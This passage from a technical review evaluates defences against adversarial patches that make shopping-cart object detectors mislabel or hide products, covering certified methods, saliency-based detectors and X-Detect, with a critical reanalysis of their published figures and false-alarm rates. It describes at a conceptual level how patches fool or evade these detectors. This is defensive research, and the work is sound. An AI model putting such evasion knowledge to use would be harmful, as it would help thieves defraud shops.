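"Far" means the gap is more than a tenth of the picture's width or height. With a stronger object detector, a Swin transformer, ObjectSeeker's VOC rates rose to 68.0%, 55.2% and 22.5%, but its MS-COCO rates fell. Xiang and Mittal report DetectorGuard rates of 24.6%, 18.6% and 7.5% on VOC, which are lower than those in the table. They used YOLO v4 and a 32-pixel patch on a 416-pixel picture, which is 0.6% of its area.

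A thief puts the patch on the bottle and a demonstrator wears it, so the patch is on the object to be hidden and the last column of the table matters most. There, the proof covers fewer than a quarter of the objects at best. The rest have no guarantee, but an attacker may still fail to hide some of them. In tests with actual patches, Zheng and colleagues found that both systems restored much of the lost AP, though less than the best uncertified defences.

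Small objects lower the certified rates because the patch can cover them entirely. The 1% patch is larger than 9.7% of the objects in VOC and 47.2% of those in MS-COCO. A bottle held up to a cart's camera is much larger, so the certified rate for it might be higher. But a thief can print a bigger patch, which lowers the rate when the patch is on the object but hardly affects it when the patch is next to the object.

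The rates also count boxes that cover only a sliver of the object. Xiang and colleagues varied how much of the object a box had to cover, from any part to nearly all of it. Averaged over these requirements, the VOC rate for a patch on the object falls from 18% to about 4%. A partial box may be enough for a shopping cart that only has to name the product for billing, but a robot steering around an obstacle needs to know how big it is.

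Certifying an object requires the clean image and the object's true bounding box, which are available only in a labelled test set. A shop can therefore learn what share of similar objects would be safe, but it cannot certify a particular bottle at the checkout.

A second patch makes the guarantee much weaker. ObjectSeeker then has to mask two areas at once, and 120 masks form more than 7,000 pairs. Xiang and colleagues tested this with 40 masks, 200 VOC pictures and a small sample of patch positions. With two patches of 0.5% each, they certified 51.7% of objects far from the patches but only 5.1% when the patches were on the object. Jing and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker performed poorly in their tests, sometimes worse than no defence. They attribute this to its restriction to hiding attacks and a single patch.

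### The cost in computation

On one graphics card, DetectorGuard roughly doubles the time YOLO v4 takes to process a VOC picture, from 54 to about 103 milliseconds. With two cards, the object detector and the classifier run side by side, and the added delay almost disappears.

With 30 lines in each direction, ObjectSeeker runs the object detector 121 times per image instead of once. Using ten lines in each direction produces 40 masked images and certifies almost as many objects when the patch is far away. At that setting, an image still took 771 milliseconds on one GPU and 117 on eight. Halving the image's width and height reduced the time on eight GPUs to 40 milliseconds, fast enough for live video. DetectorGuard certifies more objects when the available compute is less than about 20 times what the undefended model uses.

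### Why a changed label gets through

Xiang and Mittal concentrate on hiding attacks because they consider them the most fundamental. Their example is a self-driving car, which will stop for an obstacle even if it mistakes a car for a pedestrian. Such labeling errors matter more at a checkout, where the label determines the price.

DetectorGuard raises no alert when a patch makes the detector label wine as milk, because a "milk" box clears the objectness map just as a "wine" box would. Xiang and Mittal discard the class labels because their classifier confuses similar objects, such as bicycles and motorbikes, so comparing labels would cause false alerts. Attacks that create false objects also get through, since DetectorGuard accepts a box where the map is empty. Hofman and colleagues are therefore right that DetectorGuard does not suit smart carts, though they misdescribe its classifier.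 Their own system, X-Detect, compares labels but has no proof of robustness.

Xiang and Mittal sketch an extension in which a patch-resistant classifier relabels each box, then replaces the object detector's label or discards the box. They call it a strong empirical defence but give no certified rates for it. The classifier would also have to handle boxes with the patch in the middle, the hardest case for this kind of classifier.

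ObjectSeeker gets closer to solving the problem because it never treats boxes with different labels as duplicates. The false "milk" box therefore cannot delete a "wine" box from a masked picture, and the output for a certified bottle is guaranteed to include "wine". But the output still includes "milk", and ObjectSeeker never raises an alert, so the cart would bill the customer for both products or have to choose between them.

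A shop could add a rule that flags overlapping bounding boxes with different classes. The rule might also flag many honest customers because, as Xiang and colleagues note, object detectors confuse similar classes when part of an object is hidden. If two wines differ only in the lower half of the label, a detector may confuse them in any picture that hides that half.

No method from 2025 or 2026 appears to certify the labels of boxes against altering attacks. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) verifies a complete object detector, but it covers small changes to the input that make objects disappear.

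Certified protection of labels exists for image classifiers. *CrossCert* (2024) distinguishes certified recovery, where no patch can change the label, from certified detection, where a patch may change the label but any change triggers a warning. For a shop, the warning would be enough. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends certified detection to pictures that the classifier mislabels even without a patch and to pictures whose label changes when parts are hidden. *MRCert* (2026) covers certification after deployment, for pictures that already contain a patch.

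*PatchDEMUX* (2025) comes closest to what a checkout needs. It extends certified defences for single-label classifiers to classifiers that list every kind of object in a picture, and its tests use MS-COCO and PASCAL VOC. It gives no bounding boxes, but a cart that photographs one new item at a time could do without them. A proof that the picture contains wine and no milk would defeat the thief. This would probably be much harder to prove for hundreds of similar packages than for the 20 classes of VOC, because the classifier would have to tell the packages apart with part of each label hidden.

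## Patch detectors that use saliency maps

A printed square on a wine bottle can make a shopping cart's object detector report milk only if it influences the detector more than the rest of the bottle does. A saliency map can show this influence as a hot spot, and a program can raise an alert when it finds one.

### One heat map per class, or one per box

The best-known way to compute such a map comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, and works on classifiers built from convolutional layers. The last of these layers outputs a stack of feature maps, small grids of numbers that each respond to some kind of pattern. In the VGG network, each grid has 14 by 14 cells. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score of a class would rise if the number in a cell rose slightly, and averages this over all the cells of a feature map:

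α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

Here y is the class score, A_k(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of feature map k, and Z is the number of cells. The average α_k is the weight of that feature map for the class. The saliency map S adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

S(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A_k(i, j))

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 for "milk". In a cell on the printed square, the feature maps contain 10 and 1, so the weighted sum is 4.8. In a cell on the neck of the bottle, they contain 0 and 6, so the sum is −1.2 and the saliency map shows 0. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those cells probably belong to another class. A saliency map for "wine" would use other weights and might highlight the neck.

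Zhao and Chan (2023) point out in *ODAM* that Grad-CAM, applied to an object detector, highlights every object of the class being explained. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid, which discards where the gradient was strong. If a cart holds two cartons of milk and a bottle disguised as milk, the map for "milk" has three hot spots, although the shop wants to know about only one bounding box.

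ODAM starts from the score of a single box and keeps a separate weight for each cell:

S(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k w_k(i, j) · A_k(i, j))

The weight w_k(i, j) is the gradient in that cell, lightly smoothed with its neighbours. The "milk" score of one box depends mainly on the cells around it, so cartons elsewhere in the cart stay dark on the map. ODAM can also make a map for each edge of the box. Each map takes about 2 milliseconds to compute.

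D-RISE, which Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, explains a detection without using gradients. It runs the object detector on copies of the picture with random parts hidden, usually 5,000 of them. To make each mask, D-RISE takes a 16 by 16 grid with half the cells visible on average, enlarges it and shifts it at random. In each masked picture, it finds the candidate box most similar to the one it is explaining. The similarity is the product of the boxes' IoU, the similarity of their class scores and the candidate's objectness. D-RISE adds up all the masks, each weighted by its similarity, so the hottest pixels are those that were usually visible when the detector still found a similar box.

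D-RISE takes 70 seconds per picture for YOLO v3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN, which is far too long for a checkout. But it needs only the model's outputs, so a shop could use it on a cart whose supplier keeps the model secret.

D-RISE can also explain a box that the model did not report, which matters for hiding attacks. According to Petsiuk and colleagues, gradient methods can't do this because they have no output to start from. A shop could draw a box around the missing wine by hand and let D-RISE compute the map. The patch would probably show up as a cold spot, since the "wine" box comes back when a mask covers the patch. A program that searches only for hot spots would miss the patch.

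### Why a patch stands out

A classifier's training images often contain several items but have only one label, so the network learns to pick out the most salient one. Brown and colleagues believe their toaster sticker exploits this by being "much more salient than objects in the real world".

Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) report in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* that a patch causes unusually strong activations (the numbers in the feature maps). These stay close to the patch's position in the early layers, then grow stronger but less precisely located in deeper layers. They also computed patches with an extra loss term that penalised strong activations, and the more weight they gave this term, the weaker the attack became.

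Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, write that a patch appears in a saliency map as a dense cluster. They credit Hayes with an early defence that used the map to remove small patches. They also say that patches typically do not overlap with salient objects. The square on the wine bottle does overlap with one, so its hot spot may merge with the bottle's.

Every saliency map has a hottest area, whether or not the image contains a patch. On a bottle without a patch, that area is probably the label, so a patch detector needs a further test to tell a patch from a label.

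### SentiNet: pasting the hot area into other pictures

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) tests whether the area highlighted by a saliency map also changes the classifier's answer for other pictures. It makes a Grad-CAM map for the reported class and keeps the cells above 15% of the map's maximum. It also makes maps for other classes that the classifier finds in parts of the picture, and subtracts them so that the remaining area contains less of the real object. It then cuts out this area, pastes it onto 100 clean pictures and counts how many get the reported class.

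A large cut-out can change many answers just by covering the objects. SentiNet therefore repeats the test with random noise in place of the cut-out's content and records the classifier's average confidence. In an invented example, a patch makes the classifier label 90 of the 100 pictures as toasters, while noise in the same area leaves the confidence at 0.8, so the patch's content must be responsible. If a large photograph of a real toaster changes the answers for 60 pictures but noise lowers the confidence to 0.3, much of the effect comes from covering the objects. SentiNet fits a curve to the results for clean pictures and flags any picture whose results fall too far outside it, so it needs no example patches.

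Chou and colleagues added Brown and colleagues' patch to 400 photographs, covering about a quarter of each. The patch fooled the classifier on 338 of them, and SentiNet flagged 333 of those 338, along with 4.8% of the clean photographs. They also filmed a banana with and without a printed patch. SentiNet flagged 93.7% of the frames with the patch and 9.8% of those without it. A majority vote over ten frames would have removed all the errors in this video.

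Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on an object detector only once, using a Faster R-CNN that other researchers had deliberately trained to misread stop signs with a yellow flower on them. SentiNet caught 85% of the successful attacks and flagged 13% of the clean signs. They attribute the weaker result to a coarser heat map, with 12 by 12 cells instead of 16 by 16. Because the weakness was built into the model, the test is weak evidence of how well SentiNet would detect adversarial patches against a normal object detector.

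SentiNet might also miss a printed patch that makes a detector label a wine bottle as milk, if the patch works only on that bottle. Chou and colleagues list such patches as a possible problem. A hiding attack produces no wrong class for which SentiNet could make a saliency map. The method takes about 2.5 seconds per picture, mostly to divide the picture into segments.

### Z-Mask: looking for unusual activity

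Rossolini and colleagues' own patch detector, Z-Mask, uses the strong activations directly. For each channel in several layers, it computes the average activation and the standard deviation over 500 clean pictures. If a channel averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 6 is eight standard deviations above average.

Single high values also occur in clean pictures, so Z-Mask averages the scores over large windows, then over smaller ones, and multiplies the results. This weakens isolated high values and keeps connected areas. Maps from the early layers give a sharp outline but also include harmless areas, while maps from deeper layers are blurred but highlight mostly patches. Z-Mask multiplies the two kinds of map, so an area must have high values in both. If the activity in the remaining area exceeds a threshold, Z-Mask raises an alert and blacks the area out.

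This heat map shows where the network's activity is unusual, whether or not that activity changed any box, so strictly speaking it does not explain an output. Z-Mask therefore needs no box to start from, which is an advantage against hiding attacks.

On MS-COCO images with a patch of 150 by 150 pixels, Z-Mask raised the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 14.0 to 30.2 and that of SSD from 6.5 to 20.2. Without a patch, Faster R-CNN had an mAP of 35.7, with or without Z-Mask.

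Rossolini and colleagues also tested the alert on the printed patches in APRICOT. Given a random patched photograph and a random clean one, Z-Mask scores the patched one higher about 99% of the time. But the clean photographs came from MS-COCO, so other differences between the two collections may have made the task easier.

### SpaNN: one map cut at many thresholds

Like most such systems, Z-Mask depends on well-chosen thresholds, and an attacker who knows a threshold can try to stay just below it. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) instead measures how a map changes as the threshold rises.

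SpaNN adds up the channels of the target model's first convolutional layer to get a single map. It then applies 20 thresholds to this map, from 0% to 95% of its maximum in steps of 5%. If the maximum is 100, a cell with a value of 62 is kept at every threshold up to 60% and removed from 65% onwards. Byrd Victorica and colleagues call the remaining cells important neurons, but unlike Grad-CAM, SpaNN does not calculate whether they influenced the output.

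At each threshold, the standard clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups neighbouring cells and ignores groups of fewer than four. SpaNN records four numbers: how many cells remain, how many clusters they form, the average distance between cells in a cluster, and how much this distance varies between clusters. This gives four curves of 20 points each. In patched pictures, the number of remaining cells drops at lower thresholds than in unpatched ones, presumably because the patch contains the maximum and the rest of the scene is faint by comparison. A small neural network converts the curves into a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a patch.

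Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN with YOLO v2 on two photograph collections, INRIA (288 test pictures) and PASCAL VOC (4,953), and with a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures. For object detection, they trained SpaNN on the garish patches of Thys and colleagues and tested it on an unseen naturalistic diffusion patch. They used either one patch covering 20% of the object's box or two covering 10% each. For classification, they computed new patches for each picture and applied one, two or four. The table gives the share of pictures that each system judged correctly, in a set where half the pictures were patched and half were clean.

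| Test pictures and number of patches | SpaNN, attacks that worked | SpaNN, attacks that failed | Best other system, attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, one | 90.2% | 92.1% | 87.9% |
| INRIA, two | 95.1% | 95.8% | 92.6% |
| VOC, one | 86.1% | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| VOC, two | 91.2% | 89.0% | 83.5% |
| ImageNet, one | 96.7% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| ImageNet, two | 96.6% | 96.6% | 83.0% |
| ImageNet, four | 97.3% | 97.7% | 88.7% |

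On CIFAR-10, SpaNN's accuracy was always above 98%.

The paper reports that SpaNN's accuracy is at least 86.13% for object detection and 96.64% for image classification, regardless of the number of patches, but it tested at most two patches per object for detection and four per image for classification. These minimums cover only attacks that fooled the model. Including failed attacks lowers them to 84.78% and 96.35%. The paper also claims that SpaNN outperforms other systems by up to 11 percentage points for object detection and 27 for classification, but both gaps come from attacks that failed. SpaNN does well on failed attacks because it ignores the model's output, while several of the other systems raise an alert only if masking part of the image changes that output.

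SpaNN's lead on INRIA is small. The naturalistic patch fooled YOLO v2 in about 66 of the 288 pictures, so the test had 132 pictures, including an equal number of clean ones. SpaNN classified 119 of them correctly, and its closest rival, Themis, 116. On the much larger VOC set, SpaNN was ahead by about 6 points with one patch and 8 with two.

A shop also needs to know the false positive rate, which accuracy does not give. An accuracy of 86% could mean that the system misses 14% of patches and flags 14% of honest customers, or that it misses 28% of patches and flags no honest customers. Byrd Victorica and colleagues report a very low false alarm rate on INRIA. They also tested SpaNN on a wider range of unseen patches, where it did better than NAPGuard, but the two test sets contained only 22 and 16 clean pictures.

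Using many thresholds seems to help. With one patch of the kind used in training, accuracy on VOC rose from 88.0% with four thresholds to 95.7% with 20, though it fell to 92.7% with 50. Computing time grows with the number of thresholds but not with the number of patches.

The main drawback is that the owner has to retrain SpaNN for each new setting. Retraining takes few pictures, about 120 for INRIA, but some of them must contain patches. A variant avoids the need for patched pictures by training only on clean pictures and random numbers. With 20 thresholds, it reached 87.5% on INRIA with the naturalistic patch, but only 71.7% on VOC.

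In the adaptive test, the attacker knows how SpaNN works and adds its score to the loss of Thys and colleagues. A weight γ sets how much the attacker prioritizes avoiding an alert. Byrd Victorica and colleagues computed five patches for each of seven values of γ from 0 to 0.95 and tested them on INRIA. As γ rose, the patches lost effectiveness against YOLO v2 faster than they became harder for SpaNN to detect.

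This is encouraging, but the attack may have been weak. SpaNN's counts and clusters cause the same problem for the optimiser as the box count in the attack on APEX, and the paper doesn't explain how the attack gets around it. Raising γ also lowers the weight of the original hiding loss, to 5% at the highest setting, which could by itself explain why the patches stopped working.

### Blurring the most important concepts

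*Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for image classifiers, not object detectors, that uses an explanation to repair the picture without deciding whether it contains a patch. It builds on CRAFT, a method that breaks a network's activations for a class into "concepts", recurring patterns such as wheels or fur, and ranks them by their effect on the classifier's prediction. For a new picture, the defence takes the two most important concepts of the predicted class and blurs the 5% of pixels where each is most active. If a patch has made the classifier predict "milk", these pixels should be on the patch.

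The tests used a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and only attacked pictures that had fooled the undefended model. With patches covering 1% to 3% of the picture, the defence restored the right answer in 94% to 96% of cases, against 90% to 92% for PatchCleanser, a certified defence. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 99.8% to 97.9%. Blurring only 1% of the pixels restored the right answer in 52% to 62% of cases.

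The defence also blurs clean pictures, which removes some of the best evidence for the right answer. This does little harm with ten classes that the model can tell apart almost perfectly, but it could do more with wine labels that look alike. The defence raises no alert, and Mehrotra and colleagues leave to future work any tests against an attacker who manipulates the concepts.

### What the program uses and what a guard sees

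In all four systems, a program uses the map or the concepts, and no person has to look at them. The results are evidence about whether such maps help to detect or remove patches. They don't show that people understand an alert better, because no experiment gave people alerts to judge. The Grad-CAM, D-RISE and ODAM papers include user studies, but not of patch alerts.

Data that works well in a program may not be useful to a guard. The input to SpaNN's neural network is 80 numbers, which would mean nothing to most people. The map they come from is easier to look at, but it shows every strong response in the first layer, including those to ordinary edges and colours. Z-Mask's mask could at least show a guard where the printed square is, but not why it is suspicious.

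A few convincing heat maps in a paper don't show that saliency maps help to detect patches. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of systems that recognise AI-generated pictures, objects that papers on detection typically print a few maps as illustrations. Readers then can't tell whether a map is informative or just reflects where such maps tend to be bright.

SentiNet's test would be the easiest to explain. A guard who knows nothing about neural networks can understand that the sticker on this bottle also made the model label 90 of 100 other pictures as milk. Chou and colleagues used this count only to trigger the alert.

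## X-Detect, a patch detector for retail that shows its reasons

Unlike SentiNet, X-Detect shows its evidence to the person handling the alert. Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu and Ben-Gurion University in Israel built it for smart shopping carts and released it in 2023. A longer version of their paper appeared in the journal *Machine Learning* in September 2024.

X-Detect relies on the assumption that an attacker computes a patch for one particular setting, in which an object detector examines a picture prepared in a known way. It changes this setting in two ways and identifies the main object in the picture again each time. If the result differs from the target model's, it raises an alert. It does not look for the patch itself.

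### Matching the item against stored pictures

The first component, which Hofman and colleagues call the object extraction detector, starts with a segmentation model that cuts out the main object along its outline and deletes the background. The cut-out still contains the patch, but the researchers expect the patch not to affect this step, because an altering patch changes an object's label and not its shape.

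The component then compares the cut-out with stored pictures, ten for each product. It uses SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), a method from 2004 that involves no neural network. SIFT finds key points, which are distinctive spots such as the corners of printed letters, and describes each one by how the brightness changes around it. Two photographs of the same wine label share many key points, even if one photograph is larger or rotated. The number of matching key points measures how similar the cut-out is to a stored picture:

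OED(s) = P_KNN( max over p_i in P of |SIFT(OE(s), p_i)| )

Here s is the scene, OE(s) is the cut-out, p_i is one of the stored pictures P, and |SIFT(…)| is the number of matches. P_KNN is a nearest-neighbour classifier in which the seven stored pictures with the most matches vote on the product.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untouched bottle shares about 45 key points with each stored picture of the same wine, and that the printed square covers a third of the label, leaving about 30 matches. The square adds many key points, but few match milk because they don't resemble anything on a milk carton. If five of the seven closest pictures show this wine and two show another wine from the same maker, the component outputs "wine" by five votes to two. The target model outputs "milk", so X-Detect raises an alert.

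The paper's description of the decision rule is not quite consistent. The formula takes a maximum, and in one sentence the picture with the most matches decides, but elsewhere seven neighbours vote. The two rules give different results when the best match shows the wrong product but the other six pictures show the right one. The researchers presumably used the vote, since they set the number of neighbours to seven.

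A shop can add a new product to this component just by storing ten pictures of it. Hofman and colleagues stress this advantage because supermarkets change their stock daily, but the target model still has to learn the new product. A supermarket with 10,000 products would have to store 100,000 pictures, 500 times as many as the 200 in the cart trial, and many would show packages that differ only in the name of the flavour. Matching would probably take longer, and the component would probably confuse more products.

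### Asking the target model again

The second component, the scene processing detector, keeps the target model and changes the picture. It makes five copies of the scene: one blurred, one sharpened, one darkened, one with random noise and one restyled. For the restyled copy, it uses style transfer, which normally gives a photograph the look of another picture, but takes the scene itself as the model for the style, so the picture changes only slightly. The target model labels every copy. The component adds up the probabilities for each class and picks the class with the highest total:

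SPD(s) = Arg over m in SM of F(m(s))

SM is the set of alterations, m is one of them, F is the target model, and Arg stands for the adding and picking. Here is an invented example for the wine bottle:

| Copy of the scene | "Wine" | "Milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Sharpened | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Darkened | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| With noise | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Restyled | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.4 | 1.7 |

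The patch still works on two of the five copies, but "wine" has the higher total, so the component's answer differs from the target model's answer of "milk". The alterations have to be strong enough to stop the patch from working but weak enough that the model still recognises an ordinary bottle.

Patches trained with expectation over transformations tolerate some of these changes. Hofman and colleagues varied only the brightness and rotation when they computed patches with Lee and Kolter's attack, so those patches were not trained to withstand blur or noise. Patches trained on blurred and noisy pictures would be a harder test for this component.

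Like D-RISE, X-Detect needs only the target model's outputs.

### Two ways to combine the components

Hofman and colleagues tested each component alone and in two combinations. The first combination adds the probabilities that the two components give to each class, although they call it a majority voting ensemble. They do not explain how seven votes become probabilities, but five votes out of seven presumably count as 0.71.

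The two-tier ensemble runs the scene processing component first and runs the object extraction component only if the first disagrees with the target model. It raises an alert only if both components disagree with the target model. This saves time on honest customers and reduces false alarms, but a patch that evades either component evades the whole system.

X-Detect takes about 0.4 seconds to process one video of an item going into the cart, longer than the two systems Hofman and colleagues compared it with. The scene processing component probably takes most of that time, because it runs the target model once for every altered copy. The segmentation model adds little delay because it can run alongside the target model.

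### The trial on COCO photographs

In the first test, which was digital, the researchers used the DPatch attack to compute two patches from 100 MS-COCO photographs, one to make a model detect a banana and the other an apple. They pasted these patches, each 120 by 120 pixels, onto 100 other photographs of bananas, apples, oranges and pizzas, never putting the apple patch on an apple or the banana patch on a banana. X-Detect then had to distinguish the patched photographs from the same 100 without a patch.

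The patches fooled the Faster R-CNN they were computed on in 95% of cases. They fooled other versions of Faster R-CNN in 35% of cases and models of other types in 52%. As in the cart trial, X-Detect had to detect only the patches that worked. The object extraction component caught the most attacks, and the two-tier ensemble had the highest overall accuracy.

For the journal version, the researchers added YOLO v8, a newer target model. They also measured how often X-Detect flagged clean pictures from a second collection, PASCAL VOC, when it protected YOLO v8:

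| Clean pictures flagged | MS-COCO | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Object extraction alone | 15% | 5.7% |
| Scene processing alone | 25% | 32% |
| Majority voting ensemble | 15% | 5.1% |
| Two-tier ensemble | 6% | 2.6% |

The researchers interpret the VOC results as further evidence that X-Detect avoids false alarms. But it raised false alarms on about 43 of the 1,648 VOC pictures (2.6%), even though they had already removed every picture that YOLO v8 got wrong. In a real shop, the object detector would also get some pictures wrong, and X-Detect would flag some of those. These alerts would be false alarms about a patch, but they would still be useful because the bill would be wrong.

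X-Detect's false positive rate rose to as much as 33% when the researchers degraded the scenes step by step. They did not degrade the patches, and they counted only pictures that the target model still recognised. A degraded picture has fewer key points to match, and the target model recognises it less reliably after the scene processing component alters it. The higher rate matters for a cart whose camera has to film a moving bottle under shop lighting.

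### The shopping cart trial

For the physical test, Hofman and colleagues mounted two identical webcams on a shopping cart and sent the video to a server that ran the target model. They used the cart to photograph 20 supermarket products for a dataset called Superstore, which has 1,600 training and 600 test pictures (80 and 30 per product).

The researchers computed 17 patches with the DPatch attack and the attack of Lee and Kolter, using test pictures of cheap products. They stuck the printed patches on expensive products, put these in the cart and recorded 1,700 videos, plus another 1,700 without patches. All the attacks were altering attacks, and an attack counted as successful if the target model labelled the product as a cheap one without moving the box much. X-Detect might also notice a bottle that a hiding attack has removed from the bill, because the object extraction component could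 still identify it, but the trial did not include hiding attacks.

The researchers computed every patch on one Faster R-CNN, then tried the same patches on other models to imitate attackers who know less. For an attacker without the weights, they used three more copies of Faster R-CNN that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. For an attacker with no knowledge, they used three models of other types: Cascade R-CNN (a close relative of Faster R-CNN), Cascade RPN (another two-stage model) and YOLO v3. The patches succeeded in 80% of cases against the original model, 74% against the retrained copies, 33% for an attacker who knew only the algorithm, and 28% for one who knew nothing. Knowing the weights therefore made little difference when the architecture and training pictures were the same, though an outsider is unlikely to have a shop's training pictures.

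The next table shows the results for the successful attacks. Each cell gives the share of attacks flagged, then the share of clean videos flagged. Ad-YOLO and Segment and Complete are the systems that learn from example patches.

| What the attacker knows | Ad-YOLO | Segment and Complete | Object extraction alone | Scene processing alone | Majority voting ensemble | Two-tier ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
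| Everything about the target model | 13% / 0% | 40% / 32% | 98% / 30% | 89% / 7% | 92% / 0% | 88% / 0% |
| Architecture, not weights | 11% / 0% | 37% / 38% | 98% / 30% | 78% / 7% | 88% / 0% | 78% / 0% |
| Algorithm only | 13% / 0% | 39% / 32% | 94% / 30% | 74% / 7% | 85% / 0% | 76% / 0% |
| Nothing | 10% / 10% | 45% / 42% | 95% / 31% | 77% / 7% | 85% / 4% | 75% / 2% |

Both ensembles are clearly better than the two older systems, which Hofman and colleagues had to adapt to the cart. They made Segment and Complete raise an alert whenever masking the suspected patch changed the target model's answer. It flagged about a third of the clean videos, almost as high a rate as for the patched ones. They trained Ad-YOLO on patches of their own, and it recognised similar ones with 98% accuracy, but it caught only about one in eight of the test patches.

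The paper's written summary does not quite match these numbers. Hofman and colleagues write that the two-tier ensemble had the highest accuracy, but in the table the majority voting ensemble did. They also say Segment and Complete shared the best result on clean videos, which belongs to Ad-YOLO alone. When the attacker knows only the algorithm, the two-tier ensemble catches 76% of attacks and its first stage alone catches 74%, although by the rule described above the ensemble can't catch more than its first stage. This may be because the random noise differed between the two runs.

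The X-Detect paper does not compare its detector with a simpler defense, in which the shop runs an ordinary second model and raises an alert when the two models disagree. Of every 100 patched items, 80 fooled the original model and about 28 fooled a model of another type. At most 28 items fooled both, so at least 52 of the 80 successful attacks, or 65%, would have produced a disagreement. X-Detect's ensembles caught 88% to 92% of the same attacks. That is better than 65%, but the gap is much smaller than the gap between X-Detect and Ad-YOLO. The false positive rate of the two-model defense is unknown.

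Scoring only the successful attacks also hides how often a thief would get away with it. That requires both a patch that works and an X-Detect that misses it, and the two rates multiply:

| What the attacker knows | Patch fools the cart | Also gets past the majority voting ensemble | Also gets past the two-tier ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything about the target model | 80% | 6% | 10% |
| Architecture, not weights | 74% | 9% | 16% |
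| Algorithm only | 33% | 5% | 8% |
| Nothing | 28% | 4% | 7% |

By this measure, the thief did best when they knew the model's architecture but not its weights, probably because patches that carry over to a new model are sturdier. The thief who knew nothing about the model failed mostly because the patch didn't work.

Researchers have since used the Superstore data to test other defences. *KDAT* (Levi, Grolman and colleagues, 2025) trained the object detector itself to resist patches and raised its mAP on the printed patches by 22 points over the undefended model. *AntiStyler* compares its own defence with several others, including KDAT. In its tests, these other defences left mAP on patched Superstore pictures roughly unchanged and all lowered it on clean ones, which is hard to reconcile with the gain reported in *KDAT*. Hofman and several others who built X-Detect also worked on *AntiStyler*,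 but the comparison does not include X-Detect. This may be because X-Detect raises alerts and does not repair the picture, so there is no corrected output whose mAP they could measure.

### What the false alarm rate means for a shop

Hofman and colleagues state in the abstract that X-Detect keeps a false positive rate of 0%. The table supports this for both ensembles in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, the rate was 4% for one ensemble and 2% for the other. The object extraction component alone flagged about 30% of clean videos in all four scenarios. The three results of 0% are not independent confirmations, because they probably come from the same clean videos. The target in those scenarios was always a Faster R-CNN, and each component's false positive rate is the same across them to the last digit.

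The scene processing component errs on 7% of clean videos and the object extraction component on 31%. If their errors were independent, both would err on the same video about 2% of the time, which is the rate the two-tier ensemble reached in the fourth scenario.

Assume that one check in 10,000 involves a patch that fools the cart. No shop has published a real figure, and the true one may be lower. With the two-tier ensemble's results from the fourth scenario, the shop would see:

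- 1 attack × 75% = 0.75 correct alerts
- 9,999 clean items × 2% = about 200 false alarms

Only about one alert in 270 would be correct. If each customer buys 30 items, 10,000 checks cover about 333 customers. If the errors occurred at random, 45% of honest customers would trigger at least one false alert.

Hofman and colleagues point out that a thief would probably steal several items, which would make X-Detect much more likely to catch the thief. At a detection rate of 75%, the chance of missing three patched bottles in a row is under 2%, provided the misses are independent. The chance of a false alarm also grows with each item, as the 45% for an honest customer with a full cart shows.

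A false positive rate of exactly zero would solve the problem, but a test can't establish it. If the true rate were 0.18%, a test with 1,700 independent clean videos would still have a 5% chance of finding no false alarms, so 0.18% is the usual 95% upper limit when a test of that size finds none. At that limit, 10,000 checks would produce about 18 false alarms and less than one correct alert.

Even this limit is too low, because the videos are not independent. They show at most 20 products in one cart, filmed by the same cameras. In the extreme case, each product is either always or never confused with another. The 1,700 videos then amount to 20 observations, and the upper limit rises to about 14%.

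For half of the alerts to be correct in this example, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0075%, or one false alarm in about 13,000 clean items. Even a test with no false alarms would need about 40,000 independent clean videos to show a rate this low.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the shop responds. Instead of calling a guard, a cart could prompt the customer to scan the item's barcode. Two hundred extra scans per 10,000 items would be a nuisance, but no customer would be accused of anything.

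The paper recommends the two-tier ensemble to companies that care most about their customers' experience. To companies that put revenue first, it recommends either the majority voting ensemble or the object extraction component alone. Using object extraction alone hardly makes sense for a shop, because it would flag about 3,000 of the 10,000 items. The choice between the ensembles is closer. In three scenarios the majority voting ensemble caught more attacks without any false alarms, so the two-tier ensemble's only advantage there was speed.

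### What the operator sees

Each component has its own display. In the wine example, the object extraction component would draw about 30 lines from the uncovered part of the label to the same places on the closest stored picture. The scene processing component shows the altered copies of the scene, each with the label the target model gave it. The operator sees, for instance, that the model labels the bottle "milk" in the original picture and "wine" in a blurred copy.

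Neither display marks the patch, but an operator can infer where it is from the part of the label that has no lines.

The matching display also shows the operator only the most similar of the seven pictures used in the component's vote. With the two-tier ensemble, the two displays can contradict each other. If the object extraction component classifies an item as "olive oil" and the scene processing component classifies it as "wine", both labels differ from the detector's "milk", and the system raises an alert with two different explanations.

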